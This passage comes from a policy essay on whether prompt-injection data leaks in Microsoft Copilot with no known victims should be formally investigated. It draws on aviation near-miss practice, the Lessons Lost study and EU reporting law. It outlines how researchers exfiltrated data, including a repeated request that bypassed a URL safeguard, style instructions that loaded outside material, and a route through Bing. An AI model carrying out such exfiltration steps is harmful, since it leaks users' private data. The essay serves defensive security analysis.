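Varonis' *Reprompt* describes a leak in the consumer version of Copilot. Windows Central (2026) reports that the fix took from August to January. Copilot had a safeguard that removed private data from a web address before fetching it, but the safeguard applied only to the first request. The researchers had Copilot do everything twice, so the second request carried the data. Their server could then send Copilot new instructions based on the data it had already received. This gap differs from any in EchoLeak, but in both leaks a safeguard covered the most obvious case and missed a close variation.

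Rehberger's leak is especially informative because it used a feature that Microsoft added after repairing EchoLeak. Embrace The Red dates the feature, which displays small web pages inside a chat, to September or October 2025. Microsoft's engineers had made it remove images but not style instructions, which can also make a browser load outside material, and the list of permitted sites was even broader for fonts than for images. Someone had evidently learned that images can leak data, but not that any request can. In Rehberger's demonstration, an employee opened a shared Word document and typed a greeting to Copilot, which then found one of her emails and leaked its contents.

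Other companies' assistants also accept prompts in links. According to Varonis, the security companies Tenable and LayerX had already studied such prompts in ChatGPT and Perplexity. Varonis also reports a one-click leak, which it calls RovoBlast, in the assistant of the software company Atlassian.

### Does a repeated leak mean a lost lesson?

Ravia's write-up kept EchoLeak's lesson about permitted services, so the lesson was public even though no one had published an investigation. Microsoft had received Aim's report months before the write-up. A lack of written information about the Teams service therefore does not explain what went wrong between EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Several other explanations are possible, and more than one could be true. Those without a named source are inferences.

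One possible explanation is that separate teams maintain separate parts of Copilot. Embrace The Red cites a count of more than 80 Microsoft products called Copilot. Because the list of permitted sites varies from host to host, Rehberger concludes that the company providing an assistant and the site hosting it need to agree on who prevents leaks. Varonis expected stronger safeguards in Enterprise Search and was surprised that the link technique from the consumer version of Copilot also worked there. If the people who repaired EchoLeak didn't run Enterprise Search, they may have fixed only their own part, and the lesson was lost between teams at Microsoft. An investigation could have helped by assigning one person to check every list of permitted sites, which a write-up from another company can't do.

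Another explanation is that indirect prompt injection remains unsolved, as Rehberger maintains. This explains why attackers can still get instructions into assistants, but it doesn't explain Bing's role in the leak. Varonis notes that engineers have known for over a decade about servers that fetch any address they receive, and that safeguards that act too late are also a familiar mistake. SearchLeak needed every step in its chain to work, so Microsoft could have stopped it with ordinary web engineering.

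Reports may also increase because more people are looking, even if the product has become safer. Suppose an assistant has ten flaws of this kind and researchers have a 10% chance of finding each one in a year. On average, they report one flaw a year. If the company then removes half the flaws, but more researchers with better methods raise the chance to 40%, they report an average of two.

The search for Copilot flaws seems to have intensified. With *CoSnitch* (2026), a single Varonis team had found three within a year. Researchers also used Copilot itself to find flaws. For *CoSnitch*, the team kept asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically, and its explanations included an undocumented setting that made this possible. Rehberger asked Copilot to list as many ways as it could to load outside material, and one of them worked. Varonis has a reason to keep searching because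 it sells data security products and benefits from each discovery, though Microsoft independently confirmed SearchLeak.

The order of events also limits what we can conclude about whether companies learned from earlier leaks. Researchers reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft had finished fixing Reprompt, so CoSnitch isn't evidence that Microsoft failed to learn from that repair. GitHub received the report of CamoLeak in the same month that Aim published EchoLeak, which left no time to apply EchoLeak's lessons. SearchLeak's flaws may also predate Aim's publication. Bing was already on the permitted list by then, but it is unknown whether its image search could already pass on data in this way.

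Finally, Microsoft may have learned the lesson and decided not to act on it. Copilot displays images from Bing, so someone could have judged that removing Bing from the list would break too many answers. An investigator would then be examining a decision about risk, and better documents would have changed that decision only if they had changed the person's estimate of the danger.

Rehberger's leak is the best evidence that a lesson was lost, because the feature was new and its designers had protected it only against images. SearchLeak is weaker evidence, since its flaws may have predated the repair of EchoLeak. The leaks at other companies slightly weaken the idea that Microsoft is unusual, but they don't show that the lesson spread, because an engineer at Atlassian could have read Ravia's article without checking anything.

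Records inside Microsoft could separate most of these explanations.

| Evidence | Would suggest a lost lesson | Would suggest something else |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the permitted sites after EchoLeak | Nobody looked for other services that fetch outside addresses | Someone examined Bing and accepted the risk |
| Who received the EchoLeak case file | The Enterprise Search team never saw it | The team saw it, tested for the problem and missed it |
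| When each gap in SearchLeak first appeared | After the EchoLeak repair | Before it, so that researchers found an old flaw later |
| Flaws found per day of testing | Steady or rising | Falling, while the number of testing days grows |

If the gap at Bing was older than EchoLeak, more searching would explain why someone found it in 2026, but anyone doing a thorough review in 2025 should have found it first. An investigator would need to examine the dates and the reviews together.

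The last row is the only one Microsoft could start filling in now without opening old files. It could hire the same outside testers for the same number of days each year and publish how many ways they found to get data out. The count would still depend on the testers' tools, which are improving quickly, so the testers would have to repeat some of the work with the previous year's tools to make the numbers comparable.

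Comparing companies would test the value of investigations more directly. If published investigations prevent repeat leaks, assistants whose makers publish them should leak less often by known routes. Too few companies have published one for anyone to make that comparison.

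## Whether a leak with no known victims should be investigated

Without a comparison between companies, the case for investigating EchoLeak has to rest on an argument with four premises:

1. Near misses reveal conditions that later cause harm.
2. EchoLeak revealed such conditions.
3. No existing document reports those conditions fully.
4. Reporting them is worth more than it costs.

If all four claims are true, someone should investigate EchoLeak even though nobody is known to have lost data. A skeptic could dispute each claim.

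### Near misses and later harm

Aviation authorities accept the first premise. The European Union's (2014) aviation rules define an "occurrence" as any event that endangers an aircraft or the people in it, or that could do so "if not corrected or addressed". When the European Commission (2012) proposed these rules, it explained that the rate of fatal accidents had been roughly steady for years, but forecasters expected the number of flights almost to double by 2030. More flights at the same rate would mean more accidents, so learning from accidents alone was no longer enough.

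Near misses are also more common than accidents. If one in 50 events of a certain kind hurts someone, then for every harmful event there are, on average, 49 harmless ones with much the same causes, and an organization that investigates only the harmful events will ignore the other 49.

But EchoLeak differs from a near miss in the air. Airliners nearly collide during ordinary flights, so counting near misses gives some idea of the risk of a collision. Aim's researchers studied Copilot for about three months and attacked it on purpose. Their success shows that skilled people could steal data, but not how often anyone would try. Researchers also found the five later leaks, from CamoLeak to CoSnitch, so those don't show that flaws like EchoLeak go on to hurt customers.

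The reply is that a single attacker who finds a flaw in a hosted service can use it against many companies. Attackers do look for such flaws. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Quietly Patches 8 Critical Cloud Vulnerabilities* mentions a 2025 flaw in Power Pages, Microsoft's tool for building websites, that attackers used before Microsoft fixed it. This makes the first premise plausible for AI assistants, although there is much less evidence than in aviation, where investigators have decades of accidents to compare with near misses.

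### The problem of hindsight

The technical conditions behind EchoLeak look dangerous now because Aim has shown how to combine them. Before that, perhaps nobody would have singled out Teams as a risk among the thirty or so entries on Copilot's list of permitted sites.

An investigator could test for this by giving the list, as it stood in January 2025, to engineers who don't know how EchoLeak worked and asking them which entries they would examine first. If most chose Teams, Microsoft could reasonably have caught the problem. If none did, the investigator should drop any criticism of the reviewers and recommend a better way to review the list.

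A later leak provides another check, because hindsight about EchoLeak can't explain it. An investigator who had warned in 2025 about permitted services that fetch outside addresses would have described the route through Bing that SearchLeak used. She might also have given ten other warnings that came to nothing, so one success doesn't prove that investigators can pick out the important conditions. It does support the second premise for the condition she warned about. The organizational conditions, such as the division of work between teams, have no comparable support.

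### Documents between an advisory and an investigation

A skeptic might object to the third premise because Ravia's write-up already explains the attack well enough for engineers elsewhere to test their own products. Aim's interest in selling a protective product probably affected the write-up's emphasis more than its facts, since Microsoft confirmed the flaw. The bigger limitation is that Aim, working from outside Microsoft, could not find out who had approved the entry for Teams or why the April fix was not enough.

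Other kinds of documents could fill part of this gap. In an engineering post, a vendor's engineers describe a problem and how they dealt with it. A root-cause analysis is more formal and traces one event back to its causes. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, includes case studies that divide an attack into steps and label the technique used in each. AI researchers have also proposed AI flaw reports, standard forms on which whoever finds a problem describes the system, what it did and how to reproduce it.

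| Document | Usual author | What it could add for EchoLeak | What it would probably lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering post | The vendor's engineers | What Microsoft changed in Copilot | Decisions that embarrass the company |
| Root-cause analysis | The vendor | Why the April fix was not enough | Evidence that outsiders can check |
| ATLAS case study | MITRE and outside contributors | Standard labels that make similar attacks easy to find | Facts that nobody has published |
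| AI flaw report | The finder | A description that other vendors could quickly compare with their own products | Causes inside the company |

The root-cause analysis comes closest to an investigation, and it would cost much less because Microsoft already has the records. But readers would have to trust Microsoft's account. Microsoft published such an analysis of the stolen signing key in September 2023 and corrected it only after an outside board pressed the company to.

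The third premise is therefore true for now, but Microsoft could make it largely false by publishing a frank analysis. An outside investigator would then mainly make that analysis more credible.

### Attackers, effort and researchers

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. One possible drawback is that a detailed report would help attackers. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, allows for this danger in an annex. Manufacturers may delay publishing information about a repaired flaw until users have had a chance to install the fix, if the risks of publishing outweigh the benefits.

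That reason for delay is weak for EchoLeak because Microsoft fixed the service for everyone at once and Aim had already published the technical steps. The facts still missing, such as who approved an allowlist entry, would be of little use to an attacker. Some internal details would help an attacker, including any other permitted services that fetch outside addresses, but investigators could give those to Microsoft privately and publish the rest.

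Then there is the effort. METR thinks a full investigation of the OpenAI incident could take weeks or months. Suppose that three people spend six weeks on EchoLeak, or 90 working days, and that a repair like EchoLeak's occupies five engineers for five months, or about 525 working days. The investigation would save more work than it took if its chance of preventing one such repair were above

90 ÷ 525 ≈ 17%.

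The staffing figures are guesses. The calculation leaves out the time Microsoft's employees would spend answering questions, which would raise the threshold. It also leaves out any harm to customers from a leak that an attacker found first, which would lower it. It counts savings only at Microsoft, although other companies that build assistants could use the findings.

Investigations might also discourage vendors from listening to researchers. In *New EU vulnerability disclosure rules deemed an "unnecessary risk"*, Kelly reports a similar worry that the European rules could make companies less receptive to people who report flaws in good faith. If a serious rating could trigger an investigation, a response center would have a reason to rate reports as minor. This drawback is one reason not to let the vendor's own rating decide which flaws are investigated.

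### Lawyers and "Lessons Lost"

Companies also avoid written findings because someone might use them in court. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) examined how lawyers and insurers affect what companies learn from break-ins. It drew on interviews with 69 people: 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance business and five others.

In the first of the study's two stages, the researchers mapped the business links between insurers and investigators and drew up twelve general statements about how the market works. They presented these at a public online workshop with 61 viewers and dropped one after participants contradicted it. The remaining findings did not fully explain why lawyers were so central, so the second stage focused on the advice lawyers give. The lawyers indicated that they wouldn't join a workshop, so the researchers sent them a written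 summary for comment.

The study describes how a US company with cyber insurance calls a hotline after a break-in, and a law firm usually answers. The firm recommends technical investigators from the insurer's approved list and often hires them on the company's behalf. The lawyer's role is meant to help protect the investigators' report from disclosure in a lawsuit. Each side in a US lawsuit can demand the other's documents, but the law gives some protection to communications made for legal advice and to material prepared for a trial. A report is more likely to qualify if a lawyer directed the work. Four law firms held 38% of the relationships with insurers, so a few firms' habits can affect many investigations.

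Most of the lawyers discouraged investigators from writing formal reports or putting recommendations in writing. One said that about 75% of his cases had produced a written report before a court ruled on a report about a breach at the bank Capital One. He said that at least 75% now produced none. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Another person described a long argument over whether a report could state that "the server was vulnerable".

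Many of these lawyers were most reluctant to have recommendations in writing, because a customer who sues can present them as proof that the company should have acted earlier. An investigation report in ICAO's format ends with safety recommendations.

These percentages are individual people's estimates, not counts of cases. Woods and colleagues did not measure whether the missing reports led to more break-ins. They treated their interviewees' views on that as opinions, since lawyers and investigators both have a reason to defend their own profession. Most lawyers thought companies were as likely to follow spoken advice as written advice, though a sizable minority disagreed. Technical investigators thought a written report helped security staff get funding for improvements.

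The study concerns companies that had suffered break-ins, so its findings don't transfer directly to a vendor repairing its own product. Vendors still have the same legal worry. Microsoft, for example, cited legal privilege when it declined to answer one of the US review board's questions. But a leak with no known victims gives few people grounds to sue, so the legal objection is weaker for EchoLeak than for most incidents. Woods and colleagues similarly suggest that insurers begin by requesting written findings on low-profile incidents that are unlikely to reach court. Some legal risk remains, because an investigator might discover victims, or a later plaintiff might cite the report as evidence that Microsoft had known of the danger.

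Woods and colleagues also discuss a new legal protection for security investigations. Companies could then write freely, but people whose data they had mishandled would find it harder to win damages. Lawmakers could compensate by requiring companies to collect and share certain evidence. Alternatively, governments could pay for investigations, as they do for air accidents, on the grounds that the public benefits from the lessons.

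Little seems to have changed since. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) discussed the problem for a legal audience in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. In 2026, a law firm's advice reprinted in Mondaq's *Cyber Incident Response* still suggested hiring investigators through a lawyer to help keep their work confidential.

The same arrangement may spread to AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers can reuse much of it for harm caused by AI agents, including the "breach coach", usually a lawyer, who coordinates the response. According to the paper, insurers and standard-setters will learn what went wrong from thorough forensic work after each incident. That may not happen, because interviews in *Lessons Lost* found that one of the largest US cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. To get this information, insurers of AI agents would probably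 have to make written findings a condition of the policy.

### A rule for choosing cases

Even if one investigation is worthwhile, nobody could investigate every serious flaw. Security Point Break counted eight critical advisories for Microsoft's cloud services on one Thursday in May 2026. Five of the flaws scored 10 out of 10, and none required customers to do anything.

*Security and safety, plain and simple* (2017), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, proposes a safety board for digital incidents and a way to select its cases. The board would investigate high-impact incidents in vital systems. It could also look at every fiftieth smaller incident and publish a yearly summary of easy improvements. EchoLeak had no known impact, so a rule that includes near misses also has to consider what could have happened.

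One possible rule is to investigate any flaw that has caused serious harm, and to investigate a flaw with no known victims only if it meets three conditions:

- It could have exposed sensitive data at many organizations, and they could not have prevented it.
- At least two safeguards failed, or someone had already reported a similar flaw.
- Public documents lack important facts about the causes, and someone still has those facts.

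Three cases show how the rule would work. In the first, a programmer's mistake in a permission check lets Copilot show an employee the title of a colleague's private meeting, and Microsoft fixes the check in two days. The second is EchoLeak as publicly known. The third is the same attack, except that Microsoft finds in its logs that an outsider took files from forty companies.

| Test | Meeting title | EchoLeak | Forty companies |
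|---|---|---|---|
| Serious known harm | No | No | Yes |
| Sensitive data at many organizations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several failed safeguards, or a similar earlier report | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missing facts that someone still has | Perhaps | Probably | Probably |
| Result | Repair only | Investigate | Investigate first |

The version of the leak with forty victim companies should be investigated first, because those companies need to know what the outsider took. But the version with no known victims has the same causes and most of the same lessons. If only leaks with known harm were investigated, it would be ignored, even though the only difference might be that somebody searched the logs in the other case.

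The rule can't sort the eight real advisories from May 2026, because Microsoft's standard fields don't cover how many safeguards failed or whether anyone had reported something similar. One of the eight describes a command injection flaw in Power Pages, a product that attackers had exploited in 2025. The 2025 flaw might count as similar, but it let attackers gain extra privileges, so the two may have little in common. For the rule to work, Microsoft would have to add both missing facts to its advisories, and it would have an incentive to count failed safeguards in its own favor.

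A random sample would help check the vendor's answers. GCVE counted 4,921 Microsoft records over 180 days, so a sample of one in fifty would contain about 98 flaws. Fully investigating each would be far too much work, but one reviewer could spend a day on each within the same period. If the reviewer kept finding failed safeguards that Microsoft had not declared, an outside body should take over the selection.

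### What the law requires

No European reporting duty appears to require an investigation of EchoLeak. The closest is in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively using, according to the European Commission's summary of the duties, also titled *Cyber Resilience Act*. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and one on a severe incident within a month.

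EchoLeak predates the reporting duty, which is not retroactive, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The same leak would probably not have to be reported today either. The explanatory note to the European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) excludes flaws that people discover through good-faith testing. The note also describes severe incidents as ones that affect how a manufacturer develops, produces or maintains its product, such as an attacker planting malicious code in its updates. Nothing like that happened to Copilot, so the leak would probably not count as a severe incident, even though the definition includes incidents merely "capable of" weakening a product's protection of sensitive data.

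The Cyber Resilience Act might not cover Copilot. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the Commission's nonbinding guidance from July, reports that the law usually excludes software running remotely, except for remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions. People install Word, and its Copilot feature depends on Microsoft's servers, so a regulator could argue that the exception applies (inferred).

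Even if the duty applied and an attacker had used the flaw, the final report would be closer to an advisory than to an investigation. It must describe the flaw, its severity and impact, and the fix, and include any information about the attacker, but it doesn't have to explain the cause. For a severe incident, the manufacturer must give the likely "type of threat or root cause", so it could name the threat and omit the root cause. The Commission evidently expects companies to investigate, since its guidance, quoted by TechTarget, says manufacturers should update their notifications as "their internal investigations advance". But those notifications go to national response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must tell affected users about the flaw and any protective steps, but they don't have to tell them what the investigation found.

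Rules for particular sectors can require more. The European Union's *Specific information to be provided in final reports* (2025) requires financial firms to include root causes in their final reports on major computer incidents. A bank that lost data through Copilot would have to get much of that information from Microsoft (inferred). The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits this duty to providers of high-risk AI systems, and a general office assistant is probably not a high-risk system (inferred). The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive also covers cloud services, but its reporting duties apply to significant incidents, not flaws that researchers demonstrate.

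Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers and others should be able to report near misses to the authorities voluntarily. Microsoft could therefore choose to report the next leak like EchoLeak, but other companies might never see the report.
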